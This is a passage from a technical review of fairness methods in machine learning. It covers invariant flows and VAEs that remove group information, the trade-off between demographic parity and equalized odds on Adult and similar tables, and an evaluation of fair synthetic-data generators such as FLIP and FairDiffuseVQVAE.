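$$\log p_{Z_a}(z) = \log p_a\big(f_a^{-1}(z)\big) + \log\left|\det\frac{\partial f_a^{-1}(z)}{\partial z}\right|$$

The best possible probe picks whichever group has the higher density at $z$. Its balanced accuracy is $(1+\mathrm{TV})/2$, where TV is the total variation distance between the groups' codes, which also caps the parity gap. This accuracy can't be calculated exactly for a VAE. For flows, the guarantee still depends on a good estimate of how common each kind of row is in each group.

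Sinigaglia, Ceccon and colleagues object in *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* (2025) that the method needs a separate model for every group and requires each person's group as an input when it is used. A bank, for example, would have to ask applicants for their sex, and a man and a woman with otherwise identical applications could get different codes.

### Results on five tables

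Parikh and colleagues ran 1,800 experiments on Adult, COMPAS, Credit Default, Communities and Crime, and a Dutch census table. The Dutch census task is to predict who has a high-level occupation, which 63% of men and 33% of women have. They compared ordinary training with flows that aimed for marginal invariance (the same codes in every group) or class-conditional invariance (the same codes among people with the same label).

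They also varied the base rates. One condition kept the natural rates, one made them equal, and the other two removed half and three quarters of the positive cases from the group that had fewer. They then trained five kinds of probe on separate data to recover the group from the codes.

These results come from data with half the positive cases removed, which lowered the base rate for women in Adult to 6%, compared with 31% for men. The AUC for predicting the group is from the most successful probe.

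| Dataset | Training | AUC for the label | AUC for the group | Parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Ordinary | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Adult | Marginal | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Adult | Class-conditional | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Dutch census | Ordinary | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Dutch census | Marginal | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Dutch census | Class-conditional | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
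| Communities and Crime | Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Communities and Crime | Marginal | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Communities and Crime | Class-conditional | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Credit Default | Ordinary | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Credit Default | Marginal | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Credit Default | Class-conditional | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| COMPAS | Ordinary | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
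| COMPAS | Marginal | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| COMPAS | Class-conditional | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

Marginal invariance nearly eliminated the parity gap on every table, but it lowered the AUC for the label by 0.07 to 0.19 and increased the equalized odds gap on four of the five tables. Class-conditional invariance lowered AUC by at most 0.03 and reduced the equalized odds gap on every table except Communities and Crime, where the test set has only 400 rows and results vary a lot between random seeds.

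The Adult result is less secure than it looks. Parikh and colleagues chose the cut-off that maximises the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, which on Adult means predicting "high earner" for anyone with a score above roughly 0.2. At the usual cut-off of 0.5, the equalized odds gap is 0.39 with ordinary training and only 0.06 with marginal invariance. The second gap is small because the model trained with marginal invariance identifies hardly any high earners of either sex, so its errors are similar for both. Its accuracy is 78%, compared with about 77% for predicting that nobody earns over 50,000 dollars.

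The paper's figures for class-conditional invariance on Adult are also inconsistent. The main results give an equalized odds gap of 0.08, while the list of individual runs gives 0.41, 0.41 and 0.48. Probes also predicted sex much better from those runs' codes among people with the same label, so the runs may have used other settings. On the Dutch census, the individual runs are closer to the main result (0.06 to 0.07, against 0.03), and marginal invariance has the larger equalized odds gap at both cut-offs. I would therefore rely more on the Dutch figures.

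Class-conditional invariance can also widen the difference between groups in how reliable a positive prediction is, which neither gap measures. On Adult, the share of "high earner" predictions that were correct differed between the sexes by 18 points after ordinary training, 40 points with class-conditional invariance and 49 points with marginal invariance. With either kind of invariance, a lender would be wrong to treat a positive prediction as equally reliable for everyone.

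### Why parity and equalized odds conflict

Marginal invariance guarantees parity, and class-conditional invariance guarantees equalized odds. The two conflict because the share of a group predicted high also depends on its base rate:

$$P(\hat{y}=1\,|\,a) = \pi_a\,\mathrm{TPR}_a + (1-\pi_a)\,\mathrm{FPR}_a$$

At the natural base rates in Adult, a predictor that correctly flags 80% of high earners and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else, in both sexes, predicts "high" for 31.7% of men and 17.9% of women. To reach parity without changing the men's predictions or the women's true positive rate, it would have to flag 25.5% of the women who are not high earners, compared with 10% of such men. The parity gap and the gaps in true and false positive rates can all be zero only if the base rates are equal or the predictor flags high earners and everyone else at the same rate, which would make it useless.

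In theory, only class-conditional invariance still holds when base rates change. To test this, Parikh and colleagues trained on data with equal base rates and tested on data with increasingly unequal ones. Under marginal invariance, the parity gap rose from 0.02 to 0.19. Under class-conditional invariance, the equalized odds gap stayed small (0.05 at first and 0.03 at the end), while the parity gap rose from 0.01 to 0.32.

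The experiment changed the base rates by deleting rows, so the remaining high-earning women still resembled the original group. A real rise in women's pay might add women from different occupations to that group, and then even class-conditional invariance could fail.

### Removing only some of the information

Parikh and colleagues conclude that removing group information can create new bias. On the Dutch census it clearly did, but their chest X-ray results are more favourable to removal. The task was to detect edema (fluid in the lungs), with sex as the sensitive attribute, and they again removed half of the positive cases among women. These are the results for flows that aim for marginal invariance:

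| Strength of removal | AUC for edema | Parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 0.839 | 0.147 | 0.102 |
| 0.05 | 0.835 | 0.132 | 0.088 |
| 0.50 | 0.835 | 0.070 | 0.019 |
| 0.95 | 0.830 | 0.009 | 0.048 |

The middle setting reduced both gaps with almost no loss in predictive performance, probably because ordinary training had exaggerated the difference between the sexes. The base rates in the test set differ by 10 points. If the true positive rate is about 50 points above the false positive rate, equal error rates for both sexes would produce a parity gap of only 5 points, a third of the actual gap. Removing group information corrects the exaggeration up to a point, then overcorrects.

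On the Dutch census, there was little to correct because the parity gap after ordinary training (0.30) was already close to that of the class-conditional code (0.27). Weak removal barely changed the equalized odds gap there, and strong removal made it much worse. On Adult, every strength of marginal removal gave a larger equalized odds gap than ordinary training, so no setting works for every table.

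Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier papers found benefits because their methods had not fully removed the group information. Their own X-ray tests offer some support for this. Adversarial training cut the parity gap for edema from 0.147 to 0.069, even though a probe could still predict sex from the codes with an AUC of 0.95.

They also tried a noisy encoder, related to a VAE, with an MMD penalty in a smaller exploratory test on edema with one random seed. Probes did little better than chance on single draws of its codes, but the codes failed the test when the probes received the means or repeated draws, as the theory predicts for random codes. The encoder also lowered the AUC for edema from 0.840 to about 0.805.

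### Accuracy and reconstruction are separate losses

Predictions from a code can become less accurate even when the code loses no detail about the row. A fair flow has zero reconstruction error because, given a person's group, it can be run backwards to recover the exact row. But on the Dutch census, the predictor's AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.71 with marginal invariance. With the class-conditional flow, which is just as reversible, the AUC was 0.89.

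The marginal flow did worse because of how it matched the groups. At the strongest setting, training puts all the weight on alignment and none on predicting the label. A row typical of women could therefore get the same code as a row typical of men, even if one usually corresponds to a high-level occupation and the other does not. The predictor isn't given the person's sex, so it can't distinguish the two.

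Most of the loss comes from enforcing marginal invariance rather than from the bound. At the natural Dutch base rates, men's and women's error rates added up to 70 points under marginal invariance, whereas the bound requires only about 28. A method that also used the label might reach parity with far fewer errors.

A VAE that discards a column unrelated to income reconstructs rows less well but predicts income just as accurately. A β-VAE with a heavy penalty may lose detail needed for both reconstruction and prediction. When the decoder receives the sensitive attribute, good reconstruction is even weaker evidence of accuracy, because the decoder has information that the downstream predictor lacks. A paper on removal should therefore report the loss in both reconstruction quality and predictive accuracy.

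### Is removal desirable?

Critics argue that group information is often a legitimate signal. For example, breast cancer is far more common in women than in men. If a model had to flag the same share of each sex, it would either miss more women with cancer or wrongly flag more healthy men.

Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) prove in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* that removing group information can't be both effective and harmless when the training and test data come from the same distribution. They call removal effective if it takes out group information that ordinary training would have kept, and harmless if the code still holds everything relevant to the label. They assume that ordinary training keeps only useful information. Removal can then be effective only if group-related features help predict the label in the training data, and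 harmless only if they don't help in the test data.

One study tested the removal of group information in 660 training runs on medical images. When the training and test data matched, removal left accuracy about the same or lowered it for both groups. The study then added a bias to the training data and tested on data without it. Removal helped the disadvantaged group mainly when the bias affected how a disease looked in that group and the images made group membership easy to detect. It helped little when the bias was in the base rates or the labels, and often did harm when group membership was hard to detect.

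The assumption about ordinary training is questionable in practice. On the Adult dataset, class-conditional invariance lowered the probe's AUC for sex from 0.93 to 0.62 and the AUC for income by only 0.03, so most of the information the probe had used to predict sex was not needed to predict income. The proof is a good argument against removing all group information, but a weaker one against removing only what the task doesn't need.

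Defenders of demographic parity reply that accuracy is the wrong test if the labels are unfair. *Balancing Fairness, Privacy, and Accuracy* (2026) points out that a model that perfectly repeats past discrimination would count as fair under measures based on labels, such as equalized odds. Demographic parity doesn't use the labels, so it stops the old base rates from carrying over into predictions.

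Severe bias may also be hard to notice in an overall score. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports an experiment on Adult, with gender as the sensitive attribute, in which changing every positive label in the disadvantaged group to negative lowered a logistic regression's balanced accuracy only from 0.77 to 0.73.

The best evidence for the defenders comes from a school performance dataset with both biased and unbiased labels. *ABCFair* (2024) trained several fairness methods on the biased labels. Fairer predictors were less accurate when tested against the biased labels but more accurate when tested against the unbiased ones. The methods with the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased labels. This is only one dataset, but few others have a second set of labels to check against.

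Parity is the right correction for biased labels only if the true base rates are equal. Suppose 30 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women are qualified, but an employer wrongly marks 10 of the qualified women as unqualified. A predictor that finds exactly the qualified people has no parity gap, but its false positive rate against the employer's labels is zero for men and 12.5% for women, so it violates equalized odds. If only 20 women were truly qualified, the correct predictor would violate parity too.

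*Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) proves that, under certain conditions, requiring only equal true positive rates recovers the best classifier from labels with this kind of bias, whereas requiring parity or equalized odds can fail. In the example, the 20 women who kept their positive labels are all qualified, so the right predictor still identifies all of them.

Some data can also rule out the defenders' explanation. *How to be fair?* (2024) derives which datasets could have come from a world with equal base rates and biased labels. One of its two examples could have, and the other probably could not. The argument about labels is weak for Adult anyway, because the label is reported income and women in the dataset did earn less. If this difference was unjust, that is an argument for parity as a goal, but it doesn't show that the labels are wrong.

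An organisation that wants equal rates for legal or ethical reasons, and accepts the loss of accuracy, still doesn't need to remove group information from the whole code. On the Dutch census, Parikh and colleagues aligned only the predictor's final score between men and women. The parity gap fell to 0.006 with an AUC of 0.81, compared with an AUC of 0.71 when they aligned the code.

The remaining reason to remove group information from a code is that other people may use it for purposes not known in advance. Balunović and colleagues describe a data producer who cleans the data once so that the protection extends to every consumer's classifier. Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) argue for the same approach in *KINDER* because a fairness constraint designed for one task may not carry over to the next. Their method applies a nonlinear transformation, finds the directions in which the groups'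 average codes then differ, and removes them. They acknowledge that the method is still subject to the known limits on accuracy.

Kenfack and colleagues recently found that FairTFM reduced the parity gap for sex, race and age without retraining for each task, which is evidence that reuse can work on tabular data. On 12 further tasks, FairTFM had an AUC of 0.803 at its milder setting, while a fairness constraint lowered XGBoost's AUC from 0.803 to about 0.70. But even at the stronger setting, probes could predict group membership from FairTFM's codes slightly better than chance, so it reduces the risk from later users without eliminating it.

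Sinigaglia and colleagues argue for training a new code for each task when retraining takes little compute, because codes that serve every purpose are harder to learn and often less accurate.

A code meant for reuse also cannot rely on class-conditional invariance, which loses less accuracy but depends on a particular label. A code made fair for predicting income may be unfair for predicting loan default. Only marginal invariance covers labels that nobody has chosen yet, and it forces errors on every later task where the base rates differ between groups.

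A fair flow's protection ends if a later user has both encoders and knows a person's sex. The user can then run the encoder for that sex backwards and recover the whole original row, including everything that would let a new predictor treat men and women differently.

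## Synthetic tables generated from latent codes

An organisation that cannot safely share its records or their latent codes may publish synthetic records instead. A VAE generates these by running its decoder on new codes. If the codes link sex to income, the synthetic records can contain the same link, and any classifier trained on them can learn it.

### From a code to a classifier

1. The analyst trains a VAE on real rows, with sex and income among the columns.
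2. They draw new codes from the prior, or alter the codes of real rows.
3. The decoder turns each code into a complete row, including an income label.
4. A second analyst trains a classifier on these rows.
5. They apply the classifier to real people left out of the training data, and compare the shares of men and women predicted to be high earners.

In the third step, the usual decoder samples each column independently given the code, so any association between columns has to come from the code. Suppose half the codes lie in region A, where 90% of the generated people are men and 60% are high earners. The rest lie in region B, where 45% are men and 10% are high earners. Men and women within each region have the same chance of a high income, but over the whole table 43% of men are high earners and only 18% of women are.

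A code that carries no information avoids this, but it leaves a classifier almost nothing to learn. The β-VAE that collapsed on Adult would generate nearly unrelated columns, with similar base rates for both sexes.

Disentanglement does not affect the generated table if nobody alters the codes. Any VAE that reproduces the data accurately also reproduces the income difference between men and women, however it arranges its codes.

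If sex had its own latent coordinate, someone who wanted to change the data could set that coordinate to the same value for every record, decode the other columns, and assign sex afterwards.

### Tables that only look fair

A classifier trained on a generated table can be unfair even when the table has equal base rates. *Beyond Privacy* (2023) gives the example of copying a real table but filling in the sensitive column at random. The table looks fair because that column is unrelated to the others, but a model trained on it discriminates indirectly when applied to real data.

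In the example with two regions, random assignment of sex would give men and women the same 35% base rate. A classifier that recognises region A from the other columns would still predict a high income there. Two thirds of the original men but only 15% of the original women belong to region A, so the classifier's demographic parity gap on the original population would be 51 percentage points.

Models trained on synthetic tables have to be tested on records of real people. *FairGAN* (2018), an early paper on fair data generation, compared three set-ups: training and testing on real data, training and testing on generated data, and training on generated data but testing on real data. It describes only the third as meaningful in practice.

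### Generation without a fairness step

TVAE is a standard VAE for tables with both numerical and categorical columns. Panagiotou, Roy and Ntoutsi (2024), in *Synthetic Tabular Data Generation for Class Imbalance and Fairness*, used it to add rows to real tables, with sex as the sensitive attribute. They generated rows separately for each combination of sex and label, so they could choose how many of each to add. These are the demographic parity gaps of classifiers tested on real people:

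| Training data | Adult | Dutch census | Credit Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real rows only | 0.178 | 0.189 | 0.023 |
| TVAE rows added until the groups are equally large | 0.157 | 0.189 | 0.028 |
| TVAE rows added until the groups have equal base rates | 0.142 | 0.168 | 0.021 |
| TVAE rows added until all four combinations of sex and label are equally common | 0.188 | 0.175 | 0.021 |

Equal group sizes reduced the demographic parity gap by only two points on Adult and slightly increased it on Credit Default. The gap did not change on the Dutch census, where the groups were already almost equal in size. Equal base rates did not produce parity because a classifier can still learn from occupation or marital status, and real men and women differ on both. Making all four combinations of group and label equally common widened the gap on Adult, perhaps because the extra high earners made the classifier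 predict high incomes more often.

On Adult, equal group sizes produced a small improvement with VAEs and with the other four generators, which included decision trees and simple interpolation between real rows. Those four had demographic parity gaps between 0.148 and 0.162.

These experiments mix real and generated rows, so they do not show what happens when TVAE generates the whole table. The closest evidence comes from TabSyn, which combines a VAE with latent diffusion. The VAE's codes may not follow its prior closely, so TabSyn trains a diffusion model to turn random noise into codes that resemble those of real rows. The decoder then turns the new codes into rows.

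*FairDiffuseVQVAE* (Nagesh, Bagheri and Rahmani, 2026) reports TabSyn's results as a demographic parity ratio, which is the lower group's rate of positive predictions divided by the higher group's. A ratio of 1 means parity. The ratio cannot be converted into a gap without the rates themselves. For example, rates of 10% and 20% give a ratio of 0.5 and a gap of 10 percentage points, while rates of 1% and 2% give the same ratio but a gap of 1 point.

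Training on TabSyn's rows instead of real ones changed the ratio from 0.309 to 0.281 on Adult, from 0.402 to 0.336 on Bank Marketing, and from 0.675 to 0.697 on COMPAS. Without a fairness step, generation roughly preserved the disparity on Adult and COMPAS and made it somewhat worse on Bank Marketing, where the groups are people under and over 25.

Other generators also pass on large gaps. Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026), in *Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families*, tested ten generators, none of them a VAE. Without a fairness step, four families of generators had average gaps of 0.159 to 0.210 on Adult and 0.218 to 0.338 on COMPAS. TabPFN had the largest COMPAS gap, and classifiers trained on its rows were also the most accurate.

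### Does drawing the groups equally give parity?

FairDiffuseVQVAE, which Nagesh and colleagues introduced in July 2026, is designed to make generated data fair by controlling how many rows it generates for each group. It first trains an autoencoder whose code consists of eight vectors, each chosen from 1,024 learned vectors. A diffusion model then learns to refine the decoded rows, given each person's group.

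To generate a row, the model draws the group with equal probability, picks the eight code entries at random, decodes them, and refines the result in 50 steps. Nagesh and colleagues state that drawing the group uniformly enforces demographic parity "by construction". Their argument is that the generated data then follow

$$p_{\text{synth}}(x,a)=\tfrac{1}{2}\,p(x\,|\,a)$$

This equation makes the groups equal in size but leaves $p(x|a)$ unchanged, so all other differences between them remain. The paper defines a label $y$ but never sets it when sampling, and no formula makes it independent of the group. The decoder presumably outputs the label as one of the columns, in which case a perfect model would reproduce each group's original base rate.

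At Adult's base rates, a model that generated 1,000 people of each sex would produce about 310 high-earning men and 110 high-earning women, so the difference in base rates would still be 20 points.

Nagesh and colleagues add that guidance pulls the two groups' distributions together. Guidance combines a prediction $D^{a}$ that uses the group with a prediction $D^{\varnothing}$ that does not:

$$D = D^{\varnothing} + w\,(D^{a}-D^{\varnothing})$$

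The paper sets $w$ to 1, which leaves only $D^{a}$, the ordinary prediction for that group. A larger $w$ would push the rows further towards what is typical of their group, which would normally increase the difference. The paper also lists the method's lack of a theoretical guarantee as a limitation.

The measured ratios are well short of parity on Adult and Bank Marketing:

| Training data | Parity ratio (AUC), Adult | Parity ratio (AUC), Bank Marketing | Parity ratio (AUC), COMPAS |
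|---|---|---|---|
| Real rows | 0.309 (0.928) | 0.402 (0.936) | 0.675 (0.810) |
| TabSyn | 0.281 (0.911) | 0.336 (0.919) | 0.697 (0.749) |
| FairDiffuseVQVAE | 0.533 (0.826) | 0.687 (0.689) | 0.885 (0.609) |

With FairDiffuseVQVAE's data, the lower group on Adult still received positive predictions at about half the rate of the higher group. The ratios varied a lot between the three random seeds, with standard deviations of 0.11 to 0.24.

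The improvement over real data may come more from lost accuracy than from the uniform draw. Picking code entries at random produces combinations that may never occur in real rows, and the error in single-column distributions averaged 0.194, compared with 0.015 for TabSyn. The classifiers also differ. Nagesh and colleagues used the better of a logistic regression and a small neural network, but copied the other results from *Balanced Mixed-Type Tabular Data Synthesis with Diffusion Models* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2024), which used CatBoost, a strong method based on decision trees.

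The headline comparison with Yang and colleagues' own model, FairTabDDPM, is also unreliable. Nagesh and colleagues report a parity ratio 47% higher and an equalized odds ratio 100% higher than FairTabDDPM's, but they seem to have copied the wrong row for that model. In their table, FairTabDDPM has the same equalized odds ratios on all three datasets as TabDDPM, a model without a fairness step, and the same parity ratios on Bank Marketing and COMPAS. Yang and colleagues give FairTabDDPM AUCs of 0.914 and 0.734 on those two datasets, but Nagesh and colleagues list TabDDPM's 0.917 and 0.745.

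FairTabDDPM, by contrast, controls the label. It keeps the overall share of positive labels and draws the sensitive attribute uniformly for each label, so the groups are meant to have equal base rates. Its listed parity ratio on Adult is 0.543, which differs from TabDDPM's. If that figure is right, FairTabDDPM was about as fair on Adult as FairDiffuseVQVAE, with a much higher AUC (0.893 against 0.826).

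### FLIP changes the codes themselves

Hyrup, Panagiotou and colleagues (2025) intervene on the latent space in *Achieving Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Under Rényi Differential Privacy*. Their model, FLIP, is based on TabSyn and uses transformers for the VAE's encoder and decoder. They aim for "disentangled fairness", their term for when all the other columns in the generated table, taken together, are independent of the sensitive attribute.

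This property differs from disentanglement, where each coordinate captures one factor. A code could mix age, education and working hours in every coordinate and still generate a table that meets the definition. The definition treats income like any other column, so it requires equal base rates and does not depend on which column a later user wants to predict.

FLIP trains its VAE in two phases. The first aims for good reconstruction, with equal numbers from each group in every batch and a penalty that encourages the decoder to generate both groups equally often. The second phase minimises

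$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fair}} = D\big(q_{\text{old}}(z|x)\,\|\,q(z|x)\big) + \lambda\,D'\big(q(z|x_{a=0})\,\|\,q(z|x_{a=1})\big)$$

The first term keeps the codes close to those from the first phase, and the second makes the codes of the two groups more alike. FLIP applies similar penalties to the decoder's output and to the reconstructed columns. It then trains a diffusion model on the altered codes to generate new codes.

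FLIP uses centered kernel alignment (CKA) to compare the groups. The linear form that Hyrup and colleagues describe compares how pairs of coordinates vary together in each group. A high CKA does not establish independence, because the measure can miss a large difference between groups. In the earlier example with group centres at 0.8 and −0.8, the squares and products of the two coordinates have the same averages in both groups, so the CKA is 1, its maximum, even though a predictor could have a gap of 0.82.

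FLIP uses differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect the trained model. It clips each record's influence on a training step and adds random noise. With a privacy budget of ε = 3, one record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most about 20, apart from a small chance of failure. Balanced batches use records from the smaller group more often, so FLIP sets a separate noise level for each group.

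Only the VAE is trained this way. Hyrup and colleagues argue that its guarantee also covers the diffusion model, but the diffusion model is trained on the codes of real people and so uses the private records a second time. The VAE's guarantee does not seem to cover that second use.

They tested FLIP on Adult, the Dutch census, and newer census data from Alabama and Utah, with sex as the sensitive attribute. Their main fairness score is the balanced error rate of a probe that predicts sex from the other generated columns. Because assigning sex at random would give a good score without changing anything else, they also trained a classifier to infer sex and checked whether the inferred groups fell into different clusters. These are the average changes relative to real data, where a higher score is fairer in the first two columns:

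| Generator | Balanced error rate of the probe | Cluster balance | AUC for the usual label |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLIP, no privacy | +67% | +27% | −10% |
| FLIP, ε = 3 | +68% | +21% | −10% |
| PreFair, ε = 100 | +26% | +19% | −13% |
| TabularARGN, no privacy | +14% | +7% | −6% |
| TabFairGAN | +7% | −9% | −5% |

FLIP removed more group information than the other methods, and the privacy constraint did little harm on average. But a relative increase in the probe's error rate does not show how much group information remains. If the error rate rose from 20% to 33%, for example, some predictor could still have a demographic parity gap of about 33 points on the generated data.

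Hyrup and colleagues show the parity gaps for Adult only in charts. With a strong enough penalty, FLIP's gap for income was competitive with the gaps of methods designed around that label. FLIP did better than those methods on most other columns, including marital status and hours worked, though a stronger penalty did not reduce the gap in every case. FLIP can also generate impossible records, such as men labelled "Wife", because independence from sex requires that label to be equally common among men and women.

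### Smaller gaps or weaker classifiers?

Golob and colleagues tested how much of a reduction in the gap comes from lost accuracy alone. Their generators create columns one at a time, and their fairness step cuts the paths by which sex can influence income. On the Adult dataset, cutting every such path reduced the gap for diffusion models from 0.159 to 0.025, but also reduced the AUC to 0.493, no better than guessing.

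In a larger study of 11 datasets, Golob and colleagues left the paths intact and scrambled labels until the classifier's AUC fell by as much as cutting the paths would have reduced it. This noise alone closed 96% as much of the gap as cutting the paths did for diffusion models, and 98% as much for TabPFN. Neither FLIP nor FairDiffuseVQVAE was compared with such a baseline, so it is unclear how much of their fairness could be achieved by adding noise alone.

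A smaller gap does not have to cost this much accuracy, or involve a latent code at all. The method that Panagiotou, Ronval and colleagues (2025) introduced in *TABFAIRGDT* generates columns with decision trees and changes only the way it assigns the final label. These are its results on the four tables used to test FLIP:

| Dataset | Parity gap, real data | Parity gap, generated data | AUC, real data | AUC, generated data |
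|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.178 | 0.078 | 0.926 | 0.906 |
| Dutch census | 0.188 | 0.062 | 0.896 | 0.873 |
| Utah | 0.196 | 0.128 | 0.889 | 0.870 |
| Alabama | 0.111 | 0.066 | 0.857 | 0.844 |

The AUC fell by about 2% on average, compared with 10% for FLIP, and the method generated no records that listed a man as a wife. Unlike FLIP, it only protects predictions of the one label it was designed for.

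None of these experiments isolates disentanglement as the cause of a smaller gap. FLIP and FairDiffuseVQVAE both use group labels, and neither study compares codes that differ only in how well they separate factors. FLIP also lowers its β during the first phase to improve reconstruction, which weakens the pressure toward disentanglement that a β-VAE relies on. A direct test would generate tables from a plain VAE and a FactorVAE and compare the gaps at equal AUC. If both models reproduced the data equally well and nobody altered their codes, there would be no reason to expect the gaps to differ.
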